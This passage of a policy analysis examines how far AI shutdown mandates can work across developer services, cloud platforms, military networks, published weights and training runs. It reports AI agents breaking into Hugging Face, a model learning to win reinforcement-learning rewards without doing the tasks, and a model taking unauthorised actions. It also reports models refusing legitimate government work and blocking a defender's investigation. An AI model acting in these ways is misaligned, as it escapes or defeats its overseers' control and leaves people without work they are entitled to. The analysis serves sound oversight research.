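No shutdown mandate applied to Anthropic in June. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely used export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, and he notes that nobody had enforced such controls against access to an AI model before. Critics of mandates can fairly cite the case, because developers need to be able to withdraw hosted models anyway, to retire or repair them, and a law requiring Anthropic to have that ability would have added little that evening.

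The case is weaker evidence about other parts of a developer's business. OpenAI said in November that the systems serving its customers were already more centralised and had tools for shutting deployments down quickly, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*. But it still had to build Control Room for its research computers, months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A mandate might therefore make more difference to research systems than to those serving customers. It could also add a deadline for hosted models, although the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced sets none, and four hours and 38 minutes might well satisfy the Act.

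Anthropic also did not have to decide whether a stop was necessary, because the government had ordered one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports Sacks's account that the White House had already asked the company to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that its chief executive had declined. Counting from the letter therefore leaves out the time that Amazon's researchers spent finding the problem and the time that the government spent trying to persuade the company. Anthropic might have taken much longer if nobody had been able to give it an order. A company determined to resist might have gone to court first or complied slowly.

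Fable 5 did nothing to make the stop harder, and it answered requests until Anthropic stopped passing them on. Nobody has suggested that it was attacking anything on its own initiative, had copied its weights elsewhere or was hiding from its operators, so the suspension provides almost no evidence about a system that does those things. For instance, blocking customers at a gateway would not have stopped an agent already working inside the company. A developer could run a more demanding test by stopping a model without warning while hundreds of the developer's own agents were in the middle of long tasks, and having people who did not build the switch count what was still running an hour later.

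## Copies run by cloud companies, customers and governments

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic could block its own customers from using Fable 5, but it had to ask Amazon to block Amazon's customers. A developer loses direct control when its model runs on another organisation's machines. Its contract may entitle it to demand a stop, but the other organisation has to carry it out, and a dispute over the contract could take months to settle.

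| Arrangement | Who holds the running copy's weights | Who can end inference | What the developer can see | The developer's power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer | Requests and outputs, within its privacy terms | Technical |
| A cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | The cloud company | On Bedrock, no prompts or outputs | Contractual |
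| A private installation | The customer | The customer | Whatever the customer reports | Contractual, unless the software needs a licence that expires |
| A government's closed network | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor | In the Claude case, no prompts | Contractual, plus refusing to supply new versions |

### Cloud platforms

AWS sells access to models from many developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS runs each developer's models in a separate "model deployment account" in each region, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Bedrock's staff operate these accounts and the developers have no access to them, so Anthropic's engineers could not have unloaded Fable 5 from Bedrock themselves.

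AWS therefore cut off its customers' access to Fable 5 itself in June. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the AWS notice, which was posted at 9:26 pm and doesn't give the time of the model's last answer. Willison was still getting answers directly from Anthropic half an hour after the notice, so some of Amazon's customers may have lost Fable 5 before some of Anthropic's did.

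Tech Jacks Solutions lists Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry among the other platforms that lost the models. An official would need to ask each of these companies who runs the copy, because a platform can host a model itself or pass requests to the developer. A company may also offer a model through more than one service, as AWS did when it launched Fable 5 on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. A stop order that named only Bedrock could have missed the second service.

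AWS had good reasons to cooperate in June, because a government directive was in force and Amazon's own researchers had reported a flaw. A cloud company might hesitate if the developer wanted to withdraw a profitable model over a danger the cloud company considered minor. The developer could sue, but the model would keep running in the meantime.

Anthropic can see less on Bedrock now than it could at the launch. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers at first had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days for human review. With earlier models, that data had stayed inside AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that the sharing requirement left Bedrock as little more than Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Under the current policy in AWS's *Data retention*,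 AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and may review it, but Anthropic receives none of it.

The change protects customers' privacy, but it probably means the developer learns about some problems later. If a Bedrock customer's agent starts attacking other companies, AWS has to notice and then either tell Anthropic or act alone. AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For some models, including Opus 4.8, AWS retains no prompts or outputs at all. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve telemetry would not help there, because AWS would have no prompts or outputs to preserve.

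### Private installations

Some customers, such as banks with confidential data, prefer to run a model on their own machines. Newer deployments from Poolside, which develops AI models for programmers, can run models on the customer's own chips or connect to an outside service. A stop order for the same product might therefore have to go to the customer in one case and to whoever runs the outside service in another.

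Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, notes in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that businesses can't simply shut down AI that runs somewhere else. With a private installation, the ability to shut the AI down moves from the developer to the customer.

The developer can keep some technical power to shut down these copies by making the software require a licence that the developer renews over the internet. If each licence lasts 30 days, copies could keep running for up to 30 days after the developer stops renewing them, which is too slow for an emergency. One-hour licences would stop copies much faster, but they would also stop them whenever the customer's internet connection failed for longer than an hour. A customer with full control of its machines might also be able to remove the licence check, so this method works best with customers who intend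 to comply anyway.

### The Defense Department dispute

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, as the first leading AI company to put models on the U.S. government's classified networks. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. Both cases raised the question of whether Anthropic could disable a model that the military was using.

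Anthropic says it could not shut down copies of its AI run by the government. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told a California court that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", as AI News (2026) reported. He added that the company could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic repeated the claim in April in its appeal in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

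The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or a main contractor, and after that cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. The ban on certain uses rests only on the contract, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, but the government had equally strong reasons to contradict it and had access to the systems. The government offered no evidence of a back door, and Judge Rita Lin treated the point as undisputed.

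In early March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the government, warned that the company could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. On 17 March he told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that this was "reasonably likely". In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later argued that access to a deployed model was not the Department's real concern.

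Its argument about updates is stronger. A military that wants current technology must keep accepting new versions from Anthropic, any of which could contain new restrictions or a hidden fault. Lin replied that the Department and its cloud providers test every version before approving it, and that many other suppliers could also hide faults in an update. On 27 August she held the designation unlawful under a statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries.

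The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a different and broader law. On the missing kill switch, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges noting that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into the model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States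 Department of War*.

The restrictions that worried the majority can control a model without any connection to its developer. A model trained to refuse a task will tend to refuse it on a closed network too. But the developer has to train in the refusal before delivery, so this method can't be used to carry out a stop order that arrives later. An order sent only to Anthropic would have left the military's copies running until the Department or a contractor acted.

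The appeals ruling could also make a shutdown mandate harder to apply to military copies. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. On that reading, a remote off switch might be a reason to exclude a supplier, even if another law required it. Congress would need to say which law prevails.

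How quickly a customer can stop using a model depends on how it uses the model, as the government's own withdrawal from Claude shows. After President Trump told agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department gave its own units 180 days, but that was a deadline for replacing a supplier, and the Department could presumably stop a dangerous copy much faster. Even so, Anthropic pointed out that the Department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

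### Modified copies and resold access

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The freight firm might fine-tune its model on ten years of its own bookings. Fine-tuning produces either a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file that works only with the original weights. If the original is deleted, the add-on stops working, but a complete new set still works.

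The firm might then share its version with a subsidiary. Bedrock lets customers share custom models with other accounts and later revoke access (AWS, *Revoke access to a shared model*). The developer may never learn that the subsidiary exists. If the cloud company stops the original model by blocking its name, the shared version could keep running under its own name. A stop order should therefore specify whether it covers modified versions. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would cover them by default.

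Reselling access is usually less of a problem because it creates no new copy. A reseller passes its customers' requests to a host, so its service fails when the host stops. The exception is a reseller with a second source. If the developer's service returns an error, the reseller's software might automatically send the request to the cloud company's copy. After the June suspension, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check for this by looking for alternative model names and fallback settings, and by finding out whether any supplier might still route requests to a suspended model.

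A developer might know every organisation it has sent its weights to and still not know how many copies are running. Cloud companies add and remove instances as demand changes, customers make backups, and a government may keep the location of a classified system secret. Hosts may not know the number of copies either. The Defense Department excluded Anthropic from all of its contractors' work for the Department partly to avoid what the appeals court called "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

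### What an inventory would have to record

Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that organisations should identify which of their important processes use AI models, which companies supply those models, and what data and systems connect to them. That would help a customer prepare for losing a model. To carry out a stop order, a developer instead needs a list of every host.

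Each entry should identify the exact version of the weights, any modified versions and backups, and where they run. The location may not be obvious, because AWS offers customers a setting that lets a request sent in one region run in another. The entry should also include the name of the person who can end inference, a way to reach that person at night, and a way for somebody outside the organisation to check the result. It should list what depends on the model so that the host can bring it all to a safe state.

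Suppose the developer in the freight example also supplies an insurer, a group of hospitals and a defence ministry. It orders all five hosts, including itself, to stop their copies. The ministry's copy runs on a network with no outside connection.

| Host | Instances on record | Who carries out the stop | Position at 6 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 3,000 | Its own staff | Stopped at 12:30 pm; chip records checked |
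| The cloud company | 1,200 | The cloud company's staff | Stopped at 1:45 pm; test requests fail |
| The insurer | 40 | The insurer's staff | Stopped at 4 pm, according to an email |
| The hospitals, with a fine-tuned version | 25 | The hospitals' staff | Stopped at 5:30 pm, after a change to manual procedures |
| The defence ministry | 60 | The ministry's staff | Unknown |

The developer could report that it has confirmation for 4,265 of 4,325 instances (98.6%), or for four of five hosts (80%). An official could not tell from either figure whether the danger has passed. If criminals were using the model to write fraudulent emails, the ministry's copy would hardly matter, because nobody can reach it from outside. If the model had started to misread radar images, the ministry's 60 instances might matter more than all the others together. The count of 60 could also be wrong, because it dates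 from delivery and the ministry may have bought more chips since.

In this example, the ministry's network is offline, but the developer can still phone its staff. The developer's only contact has moved to another post, and finding her replacement takes until Wednesday. A current number for the duty officer might have cut the delay from two days to an hour.

A complete inventory would also help anyone trying to steal the weights, and a defence ministry would probably not let a company keep a list of its classified sites. The ministry could keep the details itself and give the developer only a reference number and an emergency contact. The developer would then have to trust the ministry's report that it had stopped every copy, although a government inspector with the right clearance might be able to check.

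### Why a hospital or an army might refuse a remote switch

A remote off switch is dangerous if someone uses it without authorization or at the wrong time. If the hospitals in the example used their model at night to decide which scans a doctor should see first, a thief with the developer's passwords could turn it off during a major accident. So could an employee of the developer who confused two customers' accounts. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if someone used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

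Less drastic controls can also cause problems. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests because of restrictions Anthropic had designed for other customers. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or negligence.

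Armies have another reason to refuse an off switch, because an enemy would look for it. They also object to giving a company a say in military operations. Joel Thayer argues in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". MeriTalk reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made a similar argument in April, writing that operational control belongs to the military and "not a tech company". These arguments apply even more directly to a remote off switch than to the contract terms in dispute, because a company could use the switch without going to court.

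Supporters of mandates could reply that hospitals and armies are where a malfunctioning model would do the most damage, so exempting them would leave out some of the worst cases. That is a good reason to require a switch, but the hospital could hold it instead of the developer. The hospital could keep the switch on its premises, practise using it, and accept a legal duty to use it when it receives a valid stop order. An outsider could not trigger it remotely, and staff could arrange for patients' care to continue before turning the model off. Bhargava told TechTarget that companies are already asking suppliers for contract terms that let them stop an AI system themselves.

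But a local switch is slower, and it works only if the host is willing to use it. Like the freight firm, a hospital or an army that runs a copy only for itself would have no duty under the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced. Congress could extend the Act to large private hosts, and the President can already order the American military to stop using a system. A copy on a foreign army's closed network would keep running unless that country's government stopped it.

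## Models whose weights have been published

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 in files that anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot can turn off its own paid service for Kimi K3, but it has no technical means of turning off anyone else's copy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that week that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn" (quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*).

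### Why nobody can take a release back

Copying the file takes little time or equipment. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. Someone with an office connection of one gigabit per second can download it in a little over two hours and store it on a portable drive.

Running a downloaded model requires no contact with the developer. Anthropic could refuse requests for Fable 5 in June because every request from its own customers passed through its gateway. A downloaded model runs on the user's chips, even on a computer with no internet connection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the abilities a developer permanently loses by publishing a model: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving the safeguards on existing copies,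 controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model.

People who download a model also make new versions of it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. Many of these are probably near-duplicates, but a recall would have to cover all of them, as well as products with unrelated names. Sharma notes, for example, that Southeast Asia's best-known regional models build on both American and Chinese ones.

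### What a recall could do

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in March and learns in June that the model gives real help with making a biological weapon. The developer and its government both want to recall it.

The quickest step toward shutting down a model with published weights is to remove the files from Hugging Face and ask other sites to do the same. This makes the model harder for new users to find, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has it and can upload it again. Meta had this problem with LLaMA in 2023. In February it offered the model only to researchers who applied for access, but about a week later somebody posted a link that let anyone download it through a peer-to-peer file-sharing network. Meta used copyright notices to get some material taken down, but it could not delete the files on users' own machines. By mid-March a programmer had the model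 running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned the smallest version for less than $600. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Withdrawing published weights quickly doesn't help much. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying it had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the files and soon put them back online.

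The developer could also change the licence, which would affect users who comply with licences but not criminal groups. Kimi K3's licence already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, Sharma reports, so Moonshot may have some leverage over them. Many other open models have licences that let anyone keep using the published version indefinitely, and new terms would apply only to later versions.

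An order to large hosts would probably stop more use than either of these steps. Many people who use an open-weight model never download it, because they can pay a company to run it for them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can run such models. Each could stop running the model much as it would stop running a closed one. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Even if it succeeded, such an order would not reach hosts in other countries or people who run the model on their own machines.

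Governments can at least remove published models from their own computers. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. According to Sharma, every restriction that Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing in this way, and a true ban on downloads may not be lawful. The developer can also withhold its next version, which might matter a great deal to a company that wants to stay up to date, but not to a group that only needs what the version already published can do.

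### Who could run a copy

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the chips' memory, with some working space for each conversation. A model of one trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, needs 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Hosts often compress the parameters to 4 bits each, which halves the total to 500 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality.

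A common AI server contains eight chips. With Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, it has 640 gigabytes in total, enough for the 4-bit version. The 8-bit version needs two of these servers, though it barely fits on one with eight of the later H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 in total.

Renting an eight-chip server at $3 per chip per hour costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, and renting two costs about $35,000 a month. Thousands of companies, universities and government agencies could afford that, as could a successful criminal gang. The number grows as smaller models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*).

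Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosts look like a partial chokepoint because one server runs only one instance, or perhaps two. The developer in the freight example runs 3,000 instances, and matching that at one instance per eight-chip server would take 24,000 chips. Few organisations could assemble that many without a large cloud company or chip supplier knowing.

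An order to hosts would also make the model more expensive for small users. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Without a host, the attacker would have to rent a whole server and set up the model. That might deter a lone amateur, and would make running thousands of agents at once harder. It would do little to stop a group that needs good answers to a few hundred questions about a pathogen, since one server can produce those in a day.

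### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the same kind of file as someone who downloads published weights, and needs the same hardware to run it. A stop order addressed to the developer has no effect on the thief's copy.

The consequences of a theft of model weights depend on the thief. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the file to itself, so there would be one hostile host instead of thousands of unknown ones, but the developer might not learn of the theft for months. A thief who posted the file online would make the model open-weight without anyone having prepared it for release. Developers of closed models often rely on safeguards outside the weights. For instance, the extra classifier that Anthropic built for Fable 5 in June is a separate system, so a stolen copy of the weights would not include it.

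The effectiveness of a shutdown mandate depends on how well the developer protects the model's weights. If a company can stop all its instances in a minute but an employee can copy the weights unnoticed, the first theft makes the shutdown mechanism much less useful. A law that requires the mechanism but not protection for the weights would not address this risk.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

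Since nobody can withdraw a published model, some researchers have tried to build in safeguards that survive later changes to the weights. The usual method is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed.

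A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of further training on the missing material, and they did no worse on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The method may also suit biology better than hacking. A model can write good software without knowing much about pathogens, but finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack it.

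The leading open models of 2026 had few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3 also helped with offensive cyber work, The Decoder reports.

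### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best models and the best open-weight models limits how long a stop order on a closed model can keep a capability out of circulation. Epoch AI measured this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the earlier model's.

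AISI compared models on hacking tests in July 2026. One set had 70 short tasks, and another used simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. In one network, the attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The best available each day, January to May 2026 | Many general benchmarks | 4 months on average |
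| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed by July. It's not clear that the gap has kept narrowing. The October figure comes from a different set of tests, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leaders by a wide margin. Epoch AI also thinks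 its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies do not always release their strongest closed models.

Suppose models with published weights lag closed models by six months. A government that withdraws a closed model in its first week keeps most of the model's new capabilities from the public for nearly six months. If the government takes five months to decide, it delays public access by only one month. Once the six months have passed, keeping the closed model offline does little to prevent misuse but still deprives legitimate customers of it.

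The lag for a particular capability can also differ from the average. If Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, there was no lag for that capability. Maldonado argues that the suspension would then have pushed users toward models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off.

Even a gap of a few months can be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Defenders may need to work faster than they do now. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

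All of this applies to people misusing a model. If an agent is itself doing the damage, the fact that people can download similar open-weight models is no reason to leave it running. Stopping OpenAI's agents in July, for example, would have ended their attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether a mandate should cover open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop every copy, so a legal duty to be able to do so would in practice ban publication. California's Senate Bill 1047, which was vetoed, avoided this by limiting the shutdown requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer could have complied with the bill by switching off its own servers while thousands of other copies kept running.

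Opponents of covering open models object mainly to the ban. Just Security argues that export controls on these models would force developers to verify customers' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about foreign risks. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the harm to innovation and liberty if the government favours one kind of model. After Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups separately appealed against a ban on Chinese open models.

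Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, but it says it has never advocated a ban. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It also argues that stopping American businesses from using them would not address misuse, as PPC Land reports.

A mandate that leaves out open models puts its duties on the companies that are already best able to stop their systems. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models also leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. A shutdown law could even make the problem slightly worse if customers chose open models to avoid sudden stops. No provider can change or retire an open model once it is in use, which AISI counts as a benefit, but this is also why a recall fails.

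The signatories of the letter argue that open models help defenders because defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. The July breach is a good example. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate it because the safeguards on leading closed models mistook its work for an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

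According to Quartz (2026), Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders in general, and gives biological threats as a case where attackers may have the advantage. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made a similar point about hacking, telling reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case shows that a skilled technical company can benefit from an open model during an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that hospitals can, since they may have nobody able to run one.

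Some people in both camps would, like Maldonado, accept controls before release. Quartz reports that Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish more open models, but only after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

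Requiring developers to test models before publishing their weights seems the best available position, because neither a developer nor its government can enforce decisions about a model after publication. The tests would have to cover both how the model behaves at release and what other people could turn it into. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model the company already offered. A legal duty to pass such a test could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

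An American test would not have stopped Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, which all come from Chinese companies. China's government could delay releases like these, and it has proposed new export controls on AI. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke sees the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, not that it is doing so now. If Chinese officials start reviewing models before release, they may not look for the dangers that worry Amodei and Papadatos. Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's existing AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to The Next Web.

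## Halting training runs and use inside the laboratory

A developer has far more control over a model before release than afterwards. The weights are normally on its own machines in a few data centres, so it can halt work without asking a partner or tracking down copies held by others. Customers lose no service, because they have never had the model. The developer also saves its progress during training, so it can resume later. This suggests that a stop order would work best on training runs and on internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company that made it. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of this work in 2026, which provides some evidence for testing the argument.

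### How a training run stops and restarts

During training, thousands of chips work on one model at the same time. Each chip processes its share of the examples, the chips pool their results, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly before the next round. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and whatever else it needs to resume training, such as its place in the data.

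To halt a training run, staff end the job in the scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. The developer loses almost nothing if the program saves a checkpoint first, and otherwise loses the work done since the last checkpoint. For a run on 100,000 chips with hourly checkpoints, that is at most 100,000 chip-hours, or about $340,000 at a rental price of $3.38 per chip-hour. To restart, staff load the latest checkpoint back onto the chips.

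Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to halt cleanly. In RL the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model works on each task as an agent in an environment, such as a folder of faulty software with tools for repairing it. An RL run can have thousands of these agents working at once, all doing inference. Ending the training job stops the changes to the weights, but staff also have to stop the agents and any programs the agents have started. A stop order that mentions only training should specify whether it also covers these agents and programs.

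After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI dealt with the agents first. It immediately paused inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Some needed further changes first, so restarting took much longer than stopping.

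The right checkpoint to restart from depends on why training was stopped. In February, Anthropic's staff saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn high scores in reinforcement learning without doing the tasks properly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the training environments. Three days on 100,000 chips would cost about $24 million, though the actual run may have used far fewer chips.

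Halting a training run does not prevent an employee from loading the latest checkpoint, which is a usable model, and running it as an agent. If the danger comes from what the model can already do, a shutdown order has to cover internal use as well as training.

### What two weeks of idle chips cost

Suppose a developer halts a run on 100,000 chips and leaves them idle for two weeks. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip most common in AI) for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GetDeploying, which tracks cloud prices, put the median rental price of an Nvidia H100 chip at $3.38 an hour on 11 August 2026, across 285 listings from 48 providers. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the cost is:

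100,000 × 336 × $3.38 ≈ $114 million

The price has probably risen since. IntuitionLabs checked several providers' price lists on 10 October and found H100s at $3.99 an hour from Lambda and Runpod, which would bring the total to $134 million. Amazon's prepaid blocks cost $5.97 an hour, or about $201 million for the same two weeks. A company that rents 100,000 chips for years presumably pays less than the list price, but it may also be using newer, more expensive chips.

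At any given price, the calculation gives an upper bound on the cost of the idle chips, because the developer can find other work for them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power for inference, and the company also needs chips for experiments. Spare capacity is valuable to other companies too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters of chips as hard to rent. If the developer found equally valuable work for half of the idle chips, the cost of the halt would fall to $57 million. Finding that work would be difficult if the developer had halted the run because of a security flaw in the cluster itself.

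The estimate covers only chip time. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face breach probably used another $4 million to $15 million of computing, and OpenAI says that its new security standards have delayed its research. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. Monitoring inference on 100,000 chips would therefore take another 20,000 chips, which in ten weeks would use as much chip time as the two-week halt wasted. If a developer restarts with proper monitoring, the monitoring may eventually cost more than the pause did.

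### The pauses of 2026

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | When the company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff access to one unreleased model | Use of other models | Not published | 20 July, weeks after restoring access |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks | 18 August |
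| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | That run | Smaller runs to test the safeguards | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Training of unreleased models in those environments | Its released products | Several weeks, longer for some | 31 August |
| OpenAI after the incident of 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Apparently, service to customers | 11 days, until 1 October | Late September |

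The model in the first row could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff limited access, then suspended it after the model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company added monitoring that can pause a session and tested it by replaying some of the earlier cases. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

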